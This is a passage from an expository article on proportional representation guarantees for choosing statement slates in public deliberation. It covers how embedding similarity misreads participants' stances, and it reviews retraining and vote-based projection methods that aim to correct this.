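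How hard it is to pass also depends on the slate's length. In one Warsaw district's 2022 vote on public spending, the share of possible committees that satisfied JR rose and fell unpredictably with committee size, according to *Understanding the Impact of Proportionality in Approval-Based Multiwinner Elections*. On all 12 expert panels, random slates averaged above 1, so passing was informative there.

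JR also never entitles a large group to more than one place. Rules that do entitle large groups to more are harder to check. One is proportionally representative fairness (PRF), which entitles a group large enough to fill several quotas to several nearby statements. He and colleagues proved that verifying PRF is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Verification is hard because a program would have to consider a vast number of possible groups.

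He and colleagues therefore check only the most obvious groups. For each missing statement, they take the nearest people who fill one quota, then two quotas, and so on. If the furthest member of a group with ℓ quotas is at distance r from the missing statement, the slate must have at least ℓ statements that are each within r of somebody in the group. This test takes about m × n log n + m × n × k steps. Any slate that passes satisfies a slightly stronger rule than PRF once distances are stretched by a factor of 3. Organisers who prefer k-means can still use it and check the result afterwards.

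### How well does similarity measure what people want?

De and colleagues tested cosine similarity on pairs of questions from the website Quora, which people had labelled as having the same meaning or not. Results were nearly the same for the three embedding models they used, with an AUC between 0.868 and 0.876. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen pair with the same meaning has a higher similarity than a randomly chosen pair with different meanings, which here is about seven in eight. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

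The researchers also optimised slates with one embedding model and audited them with the other two. Every slate still passed, but the JR values could change a great deal. The highest was 0.857, for a slate on the second AI agents panel that had scored 0.286 with the model used to select it. The largest group with a complaint grew from five questions to 15. A small difference between two JR values may therefore only reflect the choice of model.

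Neither test shows that participants would want the questions that the models rate as similar to theirs. The Quora labels concern only meaning, and embedding models with the same weakness will give similar results even when they are wrong. De and colleagues could not ask the participants in past deliberations, but suggest asking participants during a live event. Similarity is probably a better guide for questions than for opinions, because a supporter and an opponent of ranked-choice voting may both learn from the same answer about its effects. If an embedding places opposite opinions close together, a slate can pass the audit and still leave out a large group.

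### Budgets that show who is under-represented

The JR value is one number for the whole slate. Boehmer, Kreisel and Peters (2026), in *Explanation Systems for Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting*, instead estimate how much influence each participant had. They build on Peters and Skowron (2019), in *Proportionality and the Limits of Welfarism*, who imagined that voters buy the winning candidates. Applied to a slate, the rules are:

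- Each statement on the slate costs 1, and its supporters must pay exactly that amount between them.
- Participants pay only for statements they approve.
- The supporters of any statement left off the slate have at most 1 left between them, so they could not have outbid its price.

Peters and Skowron call a slate priceable if these rules can hold when everyone has the same budget. Boehmer, Kreisel and Peters take the slate as given, allow budgets to differ, and look for budgets that would explain it. A participant with a low budget had little influence.

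Suppose six people get a slate of two statements. Only person 1 approves the first statement and only person 2 approves the second, so each of them must have a budget of at least 1. The other four all approve the same statement, which isn't on the slate. They can have at most 1 between them, or 0.25 each, because with more money they could have bought it. The slate therefore makes sense only if persons 1 and 2 each had at least four times as much influence as each of the others.

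If the missing statement replaces the second one, everyone can have a budget of 1. The four people in the group each pay 0.25 and keep the rest, because no statement they want is still missing. Person 2 now approves nothing on the slate but can hold a full unspent budget. One can therefore use the budgets to tell people whom the slate neglects from people whose views have too little support.

Many different budgets can explain the same slate, so the researchers compared ways to choose among them. Under Equal Split, the supporters of each statement on the slate share its cost equally. Unspent money then goes to the people with the lowest budgets for as long as the rules allow. Under Continuous Phragmén, everyone earns money at the same rate and spends it on statements they approve, starting with those whose supporters can pay them off soonest. People normally stop earning when more money would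 let them buy a missing statement or replace one on the slate with it.

To test these methods, the researchers simulated elections in which some voters had more weight than others, then tried to recover the weights from the winning committee. The recovered budgets correlated above 0.7 with the true weights in 65% of elections under Continuous Phragmén and 73% under Equal Split. A simpler method, which makes budgets as equal as the rules allow, reached that correlation in only 37%.

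They also tried the methods on 75 statements from the Bowling Green discussion on Polis. They sorted the statements into six topics by hand and embedded them. Each statement stood for one participant, who approved every statement whose similarity to their own was in the top fifth of all pairs. An older summarisation algorithm, latent semantic analysis, then picked ten statements.

| Topic | Share of all statements | Share of the slate | Average budget, Equal Split | Average budget, Continuous Phragmén |
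|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure and transit | 21% | 0% | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Urban planning and environment | 16% | 50% | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Education and youth | 9% | 30% | 0.29 | 0.36 |

With ten statements for 75 participants, an equal share of the cost is 10/75, or about 0.13. Under Continuous Phragmén, 40 participants had less than this, including people who wanted better traffic flow, which the slate barely reflected, and several who wanted better internet and cable television. The method that keeps budgets as equal as possible did not reveal the problem, because it gave everyone at least 0.18.

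The average for infrastructure and transit is only slightly below an equal share, even though the slate has no statement on the topic. It is more informative to compare it with the two favoured topics, whose budgets are at least twice as high. The researchers already knew from their own labels which topics the slate had neglected, so they were checking for a known problem. They describe most of the approvals derived from the embeddings as sensible but found some outliers. A different similarity cut-off would have produced different approvals and budgets.

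## What happens to the guarantees when embeddings misread what people meant?

The guarantees for clustering, and the audits based on cosine similarity, assume that people agree more with statements close to their own text than with distant ones. Blair and colleagues examined this assumption in May 2026 and distinguished semantic similarity (closeness in topic, wording and style) from preferential similarity (closeness in what people would endorse). The theorems need distances that reflect preferential similarity, but embedding models mostly learn semantic similarity, because their developers train and test them on tasks such as finding documents that match a search query. An article for a policy and an article against it can both be good search results, so this training does little to separate their embeddings.

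In one example about religion and politics, a participant's opinion had a similarity of 0.87 to a version that reversed its meaning by changing a few words, but only 0.82 to a version that restated the same opinion in new words.

### The two parts of a similarity score

Blair and colleagues explain this error by splitting each embedding into two parts at right angles to each other. The preference part reflects stance and values. The nuisance part reflects wording, style and everything else that has no bearing on agreement. Let a be the embedding of a participant's own text, with preference part a₁ and nuisance part a₂. Its similarity to a statement p is then the sum

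a·p = a₁·p₁ + a₂·p₂.

Suppose the participant prefers p to another statement, q. Cosine similarity ranks the two correctly if the following difference is positive:

a·p − a·q = a₁·(p₁ − q₁) + a₂·(p₂ − q₂).

The first term compares the opinions and the second compares the wording. In the example, the total is 0.82 − 0.87 = −0.05. If the opinions contributed +0.10, the wording must have contributed −0.15.

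People who share an opinion often use the same words, so in most discussions wording and opinion favour the same statement. Cosine similarity then seems to measure agreement, even if most of the difference between the statements' scores comes from wording. The error appears only when wording and opinion favour different statements.

Cosine similarity also leaves something out. Blair and colleagues assume that a participant's utility for a statement falls with the squared distance between their preference parts. The difference in utility between p and q is then

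2a₁·(p₁ − q₁) + ‖q₁‖² − ‖p₁‖².

Cosine similarity includes half of the first term but ignores the other two, which depend on the lengths of the statements' preference parts.

### Tests on real votes and rewritten texts

Blair and colleagues used 11 datasets with 1,462 participants to test how well embedding similarity predicts agreement. Three are surveys by Fish and colleagues, three are Remesh discussions and five are Polis conversations. Each test case has a participant's own text and two statements, one of which the participant rated higher than the other. An embedding model is right if it scores the higher-rated statement as more similar to the participant's text, so guessing would be right half the time.

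The researchers then created 875 harder cases, called hard triplets, in which wording and stance conflict. GPT-4o rewrote real participants' texts in two ways. One version kept the opinion but changed the vocabulary, and the other kept most of the vocabulary but reversed the opinion. The table shows how often four models ranked the two statements correctly:

| Embedding model | Real votes | Hard triplets |
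|---|---|---|
| sentence-T5-XL | 65.2% | 48.3% |
| e5-large-v2 | 60.4% | 26.7% |
| BGE-large-en-v1.5 | 59.2% | 6.3% |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 57.8% | 8.2% |

On the hard triplets, BGE-large-en-v1.5 placed the reversed opinion closer about 94% of the time. A model that ignored both stance and wording would be right about half the time, so being right only about 6% of the time means that wording nearly always outweighed stance.

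Newer models were not clearly better on real votes. Blair and colleagues tested 25 existing models, whose average accuracy ranged from 52.7% to 65.2%. Voyage-4-large, released in January 2026, reached 60.5%. The researchers instructed two models to find statements with the same stance and values, which made almost no difference. These averages are imprecise because every dataset counts equally, including four Polis datasets with only 11 to 19 participants each.

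Similarity still helps predict approval. For the Remesh and Polis data, Blair and colleagues sorted the statements each participant had voted on into five bands by similarity to the participant's own text. Approval was 15 to 20 percentage points higher in the most similar band than in the least similar one. They also used k-means to group Remesh participants by the average embedding of their comments. With sentence-T5-XL, participants agreed with comments from their own cluster 5.6 percentage points more often than with comments from other clusters. These clusters are better than random groups, but their members are far from sharing a common opinion.

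Blair and colleagues conclude that the apparent preference signal in real data comes almost entirely from the nuisance part. The hard triplets do not fully establish this, because GPT-4o made the conflict between wording and stance much stronger than it usually is. They show that wording can overwhelm stance, but stance may still contribute to the scores of ordinary texts. The researchers suggest that such conflicts are rare in natural data, but a guarantee has to hold in the rare cases too.

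### What remains of the α-core

An elementary derivation shows how errors in the distances weaken the guarantee. Let d(i, y) be the true distance between participant i and statement y, meaning how badly y expresses what i thinks. Let e(i, y) be the embedding distance. Suppose there are positive numbers c₁ and c₂ such that, for every participant and statement,

c₁ × d(i, y) ≤ e(i, y) ≤ c₂ × d(i, y).

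If a slate X is in the α-core according to the embedding, then for every quota-sized group and every missing statement y, some member i has e(i, X) ≤ α × e(i, y). For this member:

- The true distance to the slate is at most e(i, X)/c₁.
- This is at most α × e(i, y)/c₁, because the slate is in the α-core.
- That in turn is at most α × (c₂/c₁) × d(i, y), because e(i, y) is at most c₂ × d(i, y).

At least one member of the group therefore cannot get closer by more than a factor of α × c₂/c₁, so the slate is only guaranteed to be in the (α × c₂/c₁)-core under the true distances. If the embedding halves some distances and multiplies others by 1.5, c₂/c₁ is 3, and Greedy Capture's factor rises from 2.414 to 7.24.

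Stance reversals can make the ratio c₂/c₁ much larger. Suppose that in the example from Blair and colleagues, the reversed text's true distance from the participant's opinion is ten times that of the agreeing text. The embedding distances are 0.51 for the reversed text and 0.60 for the agreeing one, so c₂/c₁ is at least 10 × 0.60/0.51, or about 11.8, and the factor for Greedy Capture is at least 28. As the embedding distance between a reversed text and the original approaches zero, so does c₁, and the factor grows without limit. Conversely, if two people express exactly the same view in different words, their true distance is zero but their embedding distance is not, so no finite c₂ exists.

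The bound describes the worst case, and a few isolated errors do less damage. Suppose the inequalities hold for all but 100 of 5,000 participants and the quota is 500. Any group of 600 includes at least 500 people whose distances are within the bounds, so the weakened guarantee still protects the group. But errors may be concentrated in one group. If all the opponents of a plan write the same sentence as its supporters with "not" added, the embedding may misplace all of them.

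Organisers cannot look up c₁ and c₂ for their embedding model. Blair and colleagues tested whether models rank statements correctly for each participant, not whether the distances have the right size. In the three surveys with ratings, the rank correlation between sentence-T5-XL similarity and participants' ratings ranged from 0.25 to 0.44. The guarantee of 4.24 for methods that use only rankings does not help either, because it assumes correct rankings.

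### A slate that passes the audit and leaves out a quota

A small constructed example shows how a whole group can disappear from the slate. Twelve residents get a slate of three statements about their town, so the quota is four. Four residents submit the same text calling for the library to close. Another four submit the same text about parking, and that text is far from all the others. The last four want to keep the library open, but each says so in different words. With the distances from the earlier example, their texts are 0.60 from each other and 0.51 from the text calling for closure.

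A text can be closer to all four texts than they are to each other, since a point in the middle of the four would be only 0.37 from each. The closure text could be placed like this if it shares some words with each of the four and they share fewer with each other.

Greedy Capture opens the closure text and the parking text at radius 0. At radius 0.51, the ball around the closure text reaches the library's four supporters and captures them. Balls around their own texts would have reached each other at 0.60, but by then all four are already assigned to the closure text. The organisers give the remaining third place to another statement about parking.

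An audit now checks whether the library's supporters have a valid objection. They could name the text that one of them, resident 1, wrote:

| Resident | Distance to the slate | Distance to resident 1's text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.51 | 0.60 |

Only resident 1 would get closer. Each of the other three texts would also bring only one resident closer, so the four have no valid objection and the slate is in the exact core. Its JR value is 1/4 = 0.25, which appears excellent because it is lower than all but one of the values De and colleagues reported for expert panels.

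The four residents would disagree. If their texts are truly 0.1 from each other and 2 from the call for closure, any one of those texts would be at least 20 times closer to each resident than the slate is. The audit cannot detect this because it uses the same wrong distances as the selection. A second embedding model may well make the same error, since wording caused errors in all four models in the hard-triplet test.

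Rules that give large groups several statements can make the result worse. Under the Spatial Expanding Approval Rule (SEAR), people use up weight to select centers. If the four identical calls for closure are separate possible centers, the first uses up the weight of the people who wrote them. At radius 0.51, the library supporters' weight then goes to a second copy of the statement they oppose. If the organisers merge identical texts first, the supporters keep their weight until radius 0.60, when it goes to one of their own texts. This outcome is lucky, because the closure text alone already satisfies SEAR's guarantee.

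### Negation and opposing arguments

Independent tests also show that a small change in wording can reverse an opinion without moving its embedding far. In *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025) used the embedding model all-mpnet-base-v2 to compare three sentences with "Global warming is real". The sentence calling global warming a hoax was the closest, with a similarity of 0.81. The sentence saying there is no doubt that it is real scored 0.78, and the one saying there is not enough evidence scored 0.72.

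They also used a benchmark with pairs of contrasting queries, where each query has its own correct document. A model has to rank the two documents correctly for both queries. Guessing would achieve this for 25% of pairs, and the same model achieved it for 8.1%.

Embeddings can still detect negation. In *ALEE*, Michail, Psychias and colleagues (2026) changed the meaning of English sentences in one of four ways: negating a verb, replacing a word with its opposite, replacing a word with a broader term, or swapping who did what to whom. They then tested whether a translation of the original sentence was closer to the original or to the altered version. Negation was the easiest change for the models to detect. The two English sentences have nearly the same wording, so wording gives the wrong answer little advantage, whereas in a hard triplet the wrong answer shares far more words with the participant's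 text than the right answer does.

Qwen3-Embedding-8B's performance depends heavily on the task. It chose correctly in about 80% of the cases in ALEE, where guessing would give 50%. *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval* (Sparacino, Toni and Dejl, 2026) tested the same model on finding arguments that support or attack a given claim. On one set of arguments, 39.7% of its results were about the right claim but took the wrong side. Removing words such as "supporting" from the request hardly changed the similarity scores. Adding a reranker, a slower model that reads the request and each argument together, reduced the error rate only to 38.5%.

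Public consultations can have the same problem. *When Models Disagree* analysed 1,260 comments on a US rule about which foods shops must stock to accept food assistance benefits. Supporters expected better access to healthy food, while opponents feared that shops would leave the programme, reducing access to food. When the researchers clustered short labels for these arguments, the embeddings grouped "healthy food access" with "reduced food access", and the researchers had to separate them by hand. Language models given the full comments correctly identified support or opposition for about 93% to 96% of a sample of 150, so the stance was usually clear from the text even though the distance between the labels did not preserve it.

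### How experts group statements

Embeddings can also group statements differently from how people would, even when nobody has to agree with the statements. In *Grounding Text Embeddings in Stakeholder Associations*, Rystrøm, Burgos-Thorsen and colleagues (2026) asked 12 experts to arrange 20 statements at a time on a flat surface, with similar statements close together. Six experts arranged Danish statements about welfare and the responsible use of AI, and the other six arranged descriptions of how US federal agencies use AI.

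For each statement, the researchers checked which of two others an expert had placed closer to it, then compared the answers with those of a second expert and of 32 embedding models. They scored agreement from −100 (complete disagreement) to 100 (complete agreement), with 0 for chance, and averaged the scores over comparisons of varying difficulty. The best models scored 18.2 points below the agreement between experts on the welfare statements, 26.9 below on responsible AI and 16.1 below on the US descriptions. A gap of 26.9 points means a model matched an expert in about 13 fewer of every 100 comparisons than another expert did.

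The Danish examples suggest a reason. Experts placed a complaint about central regulation of municipalities near one about how long it takes to revise the Budget Law, because both concern the same constraint on local government. The best model placed the first complaint closer to a statement about inequality and polarisation. The model also grouped AI concerns about deliberate manipulation, historical bias and the difficulty of checking facts, which share vocabulary but have different causes and require different policies.

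Models that matched the experts' arrangements better also produced clusters more like theirs. The rank correlation between arrangement scores and clustering scores was 0.86, which is unsurprising because both come from the same expert layouts. The correlation between clustering scores and a standard benchmark for embedding models was 0.56. The model that did best in the exercise ranked only 14th on the Danish part of that benchmark, which suggests that organisers should test models on their own material.

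The small panels limit what can be concluded from the study, and the experts' clusters agreed only moderately, scoring 0.33 on the Danish data on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. The experts also judged how statements relate to each other, not which ones they would endorse, so the study finds an additional source of error rather than measuring preferential similarity. The model errors also varied slightly with who wrote the statements. For the best models, the gap was 2.8 points between men and women and 6.8 points between political parties.

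### Minority languages

When participants write in several languages, embeddings may separate people who agree. *Steering beyond Language (2026)* tested an older language model, LLaMA-2-7B, without training it to produce embeddings. Sentences in eight languages clustered by language, and in 36.2% of comparisons an unrelated sentence was closer to a text than its translation. Models trained for multilingual embeddings should do better, but in ALEE their accuracy was higher for languages with more training data. For Romansh, a Swiss language with about 60,000 speakers, accuracy was typically 10% to 20% below a model's average.

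Clustering has similar problems. *Claim2Vec (2026)* trained a model to group versions of the same factual claim across languages. Errors remained more common in languages such as Macedonian, Danish and Slovak than in English, French or Spanish, possibly because the training data contained less text in those languages.

Suppose 600 participants share an opinion and the quota is 500. If 350 write in German and 250 in Romansh, and the embedding separates the languages, neither group is large enough to claim a place. Supporters and opponents of a plan could also end up in the same cluster mainly because they all write in Romansh.

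### Texts with several views, or too little text

A single embedding has to represent everything a participant wrote, so a comment that makes several arguments still gets only one position. In *When Models Disagree*, four language models often chose different categories for such comments because no single category was adequate.

A group can lose its guarantee when its members' texts cover several topics. Suppose that 500 participants, a full quota, share one opinion, and each also raises two unrelated topics that nobody else mentions. If all topics are at right angles and each text's embedding points in the average direction of its three topics, its similarity to the shared opinion is 1/√3, or 0.58, which corresponds to a distance of 0.92. With a factor of 2.414, the α-core guarantees only that at least one of these people has a statement within 2.22. Embeddings of length 1 are never more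 than 2 apart, so any statement would satisfy the guarantee. Splitting the texts by topic would help, provided that the system still counts people rather than fragments.

Very short texts cause a different problem. Blair and colleagues had GPT-4o classify 913 errors that remained after they retrained sentence-T5-XL to focus on stance. In about a fifth of them, the participant's text contained too little information to predict the preference. This accounted for 73% of the errors in the Polis discussion about Bowling Green, where comments are short, but only 6% in the surveys by Fish and colleagues, where people wrote at length. No embedding model can recover an opinion that a participant did not express, so organisers would have to ask for more detail.

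### Is similarity good enough for questions?

Stance matters less when De and colleagues use cosine similarity to select questions for experts, because one answer can serve both sides. "Would ranked-choice voting cost more?" and "Would ranked-choice voting cost less?" have a small true distance, so an embedding that places them close together is accurate, and their opposite wording does not push c₁ towards zero.

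The argument works best for questions about facts. Participants also ask how to achieve something, and the answer then depends on their goal. "How can we introduce ranked-choice voting?" and "How can we prevent ranked-choice voting?" share most of their words but need different answers. Shared vocabulary can also hide differences in subject, as it did when the model in the Danish study grouped manipulation with historical bias. A panel that explained how to detect deliberate manipulation would not have answered a participant who asked why an AI system repeats old stereotypes, even if the embedding placed the two questions close together.

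## Can embeddings be made to track agreement instead of wording?

An embedding can place a participant closer to an opponent who uses the same words than to an ally who uses different ones. Blair and colleagues tested two ways to correct this. The first retrains the embedding model once, for use on any topic, and needs no votes. The second leaves the model unchanged and uses votes from the discussion to learn which differences between texts matter.

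### Retraining on rewritten opinions

The first method, decorrelated preference tuning, trains the model on artificial examples in which wording points to the wrong answer. Blair and colleagues collected 2,000 political and social issues and had Claude Sonnet 4 write five opinions on each. GPT-4o then used these opinions to make triplets like those in the earlier hard test. Each triplet contains an opinion, a rewrite that keeps its stance in new words, and a rewrite that reverses its stance in mostly the same words.

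For an opinion a, an agreeing rewrite p and a reversed rewrite n, training minimises the loss

log(1 + e^−(cos(a, p) − cos(a, n))),

which falls as p becomes more similar to a than n is. Training uses 750 triplets and takes less than 20 minutes on one graphics processor.

A theorem explains why this should help. Multiply the nuisance part of cosine similarity, which reflects wording and style, by a weight λ, so that λ = 1 gives ordinary cosine similarity and λ = 0 ignores wording. The score of p minus the score of n is then

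Δ₁ + λΔ₂,

where Δ₁ comes from the preference parts and Δ₂ from the nuisance parts. Suppose that, for any given preference parts, Δ₂ is zero or negative on average, and that it is negative for some of them. The expected loss is then lower for every λ from 0 up to, but not including, 1 than it is at λ = 1.

The proof has two steps:

- At λ = 0, a small increase in λ adds a little of Δ₂ to the difference between the scores. Since Δ₂ is negative on average, this raises the expected loss.
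- The loss is convex in λ, so its slope never decreases. The expected loss therefore keeps rising all the way to λ = 1.

In the earlier example about religion and politics, if opinion contributes +0.10 to the difference and wording contributes −0.15, the order is correct when λ is below two-thirds.

The theorem concerns hard triplets and a score with one adjustable weight, λ. It does not prove that retraining a neural network finds a better weight, or that the result will predict real votes. It also implies that training can go too far. At λ = 0, the loss still rises as λ increases, so slightly negative weights give an even lower loss, but they would treat shared wording as a sign of disagreement. Blair and colleagues therefore stop training early.

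### Large gains on hard cases, small gains on real votes

The table shows how often each model ranked two statements correctly before and after retraining:

| Embedding model | Real votes | Hard triplets |
|---|---|---|
| sentence-T5-XL | 65.2% → 68.6% | 48.3% → 80.0% |
| e5-large-v2 | 60.4% → 63.0% | 26.7% → 78.7% |
| BGE-large-en-v1.5 | 59.2% → 61.1% | 6.3% → 32.8% |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 57.8% → 58.6% | 8.2% → 27.4% |

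The last two models still rate the reversed opinion as closer in about seven out of ten hard triplets. Sentence-T5-XL's gain of 3.4 points on real votes is an average over 11 datasets of very different sizes. The largest gain, 12 points, came from a Polis discussion of Brexit with 11 participants. Accuracy fell on three datasets, including a drop of 7.3 points in a discussion of universal basic income with 15 participants. When every participant counts equally, the average gain is 2.0 points. Accuracy rose for 52% of the participants in the test and fell for 31%.

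When Blair and colleagues trained the model on triplets in which wording and stance agreed, it still achieved about half of this gain on real votes, reaching 67.0%. On hard triplets it reached only 59.3%. Training on triplets in which wording and stance conflict therefore matters most where wording is a misleading guide to stance.

The retrained model probably learned to track stance rather than GPT-4o's habits, even though GPT-4o wrote both the training and the test triplets, because training on rewrites by Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave 80.3% on the same test. Wording is still the main source of error. GPT-4o attributed 61% of the retrained model's remaining mistakes to wording and another 17% to subtle differences in values.

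### Learning from votes on the topic

The second method learns a projection, a linear map L that turns each embedding into a shorter list of numbers. It applies the same map to the participant's text a and to a statement x, and predicts the participant's utility as

−‖L(a) − L(x)‖².

The closer a statement is to the participant after projection, the higher its utility. Blair and colleagues fitted a separate projection for each discussion, using pairs of statements in which a participant had rated one higher than the other. With sentence-T5-XL left unchanged, this method ranked 77.6% of pairs correctly on real votes and 81.1% on hard triplets, although the projections had not been trained on any hard triplets. The model's embeddings must therefore already contain information about stance that ordinary cosine similarity uses badly.

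Accuracy stopped improving at about 20 dimensions. About 50 labelled comparisons per topic were enough to beat the retrained model, and accuracy levelled off after about 1,000. Collecting these comparisons takes few votes, since a participant who agrees with five statements and disagrees with five others provides 25. But 50 comparisons from two people would be a poor guide to everyone else's views, so organisers should collect them from many participants.

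The 77.6% may be too high for new statements. The researchers tested the map on participants whose votes it had not used, but not necessarily on new statements. In the first abortion survey, all participants rated the same five statements, so the map could learn which ones were popular.

The researchers also changed the formula in three ways to test its assumptions:

| Formula | Real votes | Hard triplets |
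|---|---|---|
| Distance, same linear map for both texts | 77.6% | 81.1% |
| Distance, nonlinear map | 73.5% | 66.5% |
| Distance, different maps for participants and statements | 77.0% | 73.7% |
| Inner product instead of distance | 77.9% | 73.3% |

The nonlinear map did worse on both tests, probably because it fitted the training votes too closely. The other two changes made almost no difference on real votes. Real votes are therefore compatible with fair clustering's assumption that people prefer nearby statements, but only the artificial triplets support it over an inner product.

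Combining the two methods by fitting a projection to the retrained model gave a score of 78.0% on real votes, hardly more than before, but 87.4% on hard triplets. Organisers who already have votes would therefore benefit from retraining mainly when people who disagree use similar wording.

### Do opinion groups improve?

Blair and colleagues used k-means to sort the participants of three Remesh discussions into three, five, eight and ten groups, based on the average embedding of each person's comments. They compared how often people agreed with comments from their own group and with comments from other groups. The difference averaged 5.6 percentage points over the 12 cases with the original model, 6.7 with the retrained one and 6.6 with the projection.

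The improvement from retraining is small but statistically clear, while the improvement from the projection could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.3 to 3.1 points), even though the researchers fitted each projection to votes from the same discussion. In the discussion about foreign intervention, the projection made a difference of more than 10 points with three or five groups, but only 0.7 points with eight. Better predictions for individuals do not guarantee coherent groups, and none of these tests used a proportional method such as Greedy Capture.

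### Can the distances be trusted?

The core factor depends on how many times closer one statement is than another, so ranking statements correctly is not enough. In the example about religion and politics, retraining changed the similarity of the agreeing text from 0.82 to 0.81 and that of the reversed text from 0.87 to 0.79. The distances are now 0.62 and 0.65, so the order is right, but the agreeing text is only slightly closer.

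This would be enough to correct the result for the four library supporters in the earlier example. Their texts would now be 0.62 from each other and 0.65 from the call to close the library, so Greedy Capture would open one of their own texts before the opposing text could capture them. But the general guarantee hardly improves. If the reversed text is truly ten times as far away as the agreeing one, the worst-case core factor is still at least 23, compared with 28 before.

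The projection separates the two texts much more clearly, with similarities of 0.99 and −0.74. But votes cannot be used to check whether its distances are in the right proportion, because the training loss depends only on the difference between two squared distances. Squared distances of 1 and 4 differ by 3, as do 6 and 9, but one statement is twice as far away as the other in the first case and only 1.22 times as far in the second. Both cases predict the same votes, yet a group would have a valid complaint at a core factor of 1.5 only in the first case. Using one map for participants and statements limits which distances are possible, but separate maps fitted real votes almost equally well.

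Ratings from the three surveys by Fish and colleagues provide some further evidence. The rank correlation between similarity and ratings rose from 0.25–0.44 to 0.39–0.61 with retraining, and to 0.33–0.72 with projection. Similarity therefore follows the order of the ratings better, but this does not mean that a statement at twice the distance is twice as bad, so a core factor calculated from either repaired embedding is still an estimate.

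### Earlier stance-aware encoders

Earlier embedding models built to separate opposing views did worse on the same votes than the original sentence-T5-XL. StanceAware-SBERT, a 2024 model for opinion mining, averaged 58.5%. It reached 68.1% on Seattle's minimum wage but only 36.4% on chatbot personalisation, which is worse than guessing.

A model from *SparseCL* (2024) averaged 57.2%, but it is meant to find texts that contradict a given passage. According to *MOLDCAST* (2026), the full method also checks whether two embeddings differ strongly in only a few coordinates, which its developers expect when texts contradict each other. Blair and colleagues used only cosine similarity, so they did not test the full method.

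Training on stance can also make a model worse at recognising topics. Sparacino and colleagues retrained Qwen3-Embedding-8B to find arguments for or against a claim. This cut results on the wrong side from 39.7% to 2%, but on another set of arguments, results with the right stance but the wrong topic rose from 5.6% to 12.9%. In a consultation, such a model might group opponents of a road with opponents of a library. Adding examples about other topics to the training data reduced the problem for this model, but made a smaller model, Instructor-XL, worse at recognising stance again.

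Training on votes from many topics has not solved the problem either. In *A semantic embedding space based on large language models*, Lee, Aiyappa and colleagues (2024) retrained a model on 197,306 votes from an online debating site. This raised its accuracy in predicting which side a user would take in a new debate from 56.5% to only 59.0%. Always guessing the more common side was right 53.2% of the time. Predictions were better for users with longer voting histories, which supports collecting votes on the topic at hand, although some of the site's debates were about frivolous questions.

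### Choosing a way to estimate agreement

If organisers have only texts and can't contact the participants again, a retrained model is the least demanding improvement, because it processes each text once and needs no votes. But it still gets nearly a third of comparisons wrong, so organisers should not present the resulting groups as measurements of opinion.

If participants can vote, a projection is better and takes little computation. However, voting takes some of their time, and the projection has to be fitted again for each topic and still gets more than a fifth of comparisons wrong. Choosing carefully which votes to ask for may reduce the number needed. Blair, Armstrong and colleagues (2026) found this in simulations in *Probably Approximately Consensus*, but they assumed that all opinions lie on a line.

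A language model can predict agreement without votes on every statement. Fish and colleagues report that, in the first abortion survey, GPT-4o correctly predicted which of two statements a person rated higher 87.4% of the time. The retrained embedding model reached 81.8% there, and the projection 88.3%. The methods had different information, since GPT-4o had the person's other four ratings, while the projection had learned from other people's ratings of the same statements.

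GPT-4o's accuracy required participants' time and a lot of computation. Participants spent a median of 26 minutes on the survey, and a language model has to make a prediction for every pair of participant and statement. With 5,000 participants and 5,000 texts, that is 25 million predictions, compared with 5,000 texts to embed. Organisers could use embeddings to choose a few hundred candidates and a language model to compare those, but statements that the embeddings wrongly exclude would never reach the language model. The guarantee would still depend on how accurate the language model's predictions are.

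The most reliable check is to show each participant the finished slate and ask which statement represents their views, with "none of these" as an option. If fewer than n/k people choose "none", the slate satisfies justified representation (JR) with respect to every statement that anyone could write, because violating JR requires at least n/k people who approve nothing on the slate. To be safe, organisers can count everyone who doesn't reply as "none".

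Ratings allow a stronger conclusion. In the second abortion sample of Fish and colleagues, only 16 of 100 people rated their assigned statement below "excellently", fewer than the 20 needed for a valid complaint under balanced justified representation (BJR). No missing statement could therefore have given a group a valid complaint at that level or any lower one. A group could have had one only if its members would have rated another statement "exceptionally".

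Organisers should also ask people whether they agree with their own submitted text, because every method based on embeddings assumes they do. Gelauff used authors' earlier votes in 119 Polis conversations to predict whether they would agree with their own statements. He could make a prediction for 6,980 participant statements, and he predicted that the author would disagree with 18.5% of them. Polis never asks authors to vote on their own statements, so he could not check how many actually disagreed.

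If a quota or more choose "none of these", organisers still don't know whether these people share a view or which statement would represent them. The organisers would have to ask them for new statements, collect votes on those and select the slate again.

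## Which minorities do these guarantees leave out?

Even if the distances were accurate, the guarantees would cover only people who took part and who belong to a large enough group that agrees on a statement.

### Groups below the quota

With 5,000 participants and ten statements, the Hare quota is 500. If 400 people agree completely, the slate can omit their opinion and still satisfy every rule described so far. They may get one of the places that justified representation (JR) leaves open, but only if the organisers or the algorithm happen to choose their statement.

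With a slate of 13 statements, the quota would be 385, so the group of 400 would have a claim to representation. Under the Droop quota, 12 statements would be enough. A group of 50 would need a slate of 100, which is no longer a short list. The choice of k therefore determines which minorities are guaranteed representation, and the theorems don't establish which k is right. Organisers who choose k after reading the responses could set it so that a group they find awkward just misses the quota. Announcing k in advance prevents this, and printing the quota beside the slate shows readers how large a group could be left out.

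Kraiczy and colleagues asked 310 simulated people whether pension fund managers should be allowed to consider ethical or political factors, then selected four of the answers. About 80% said yes, so the dissenters fell short of the 25% needed to guarantee a place. K-means and random selection included dissenting answers anyway. This gave the majority less than its share, so both slates failed the proportionality test. A reader who wants to know whether anybody objects may still find them more useful than a slate that passes.

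In the same experiments, the method that predicts people's answers before selecting a slate passed the test less often as the slate grew from three answers to ten. Kraiczy and colleagues suspect that prediction errors matter more for small groups. If so, organisers who lengthen a slate to include smaller minorities depend more on accurate predictions.

The quota also ignores how much is at stake for each person. If the 400 live beside a proposed road and the other participants don't, each of the 400 still counts the same as anyone else. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) discuss this problem for decisions about AI development in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*. They argue that some groups' preferences may deserve more weight, and that the public should decide the weights democratically, for example through a council advised by experts. In the road consultation, a simpler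 option is to give the 400 residents a separate slate. If that slate had four statements, its quota would be 100 residents.

### Groups without a common statement

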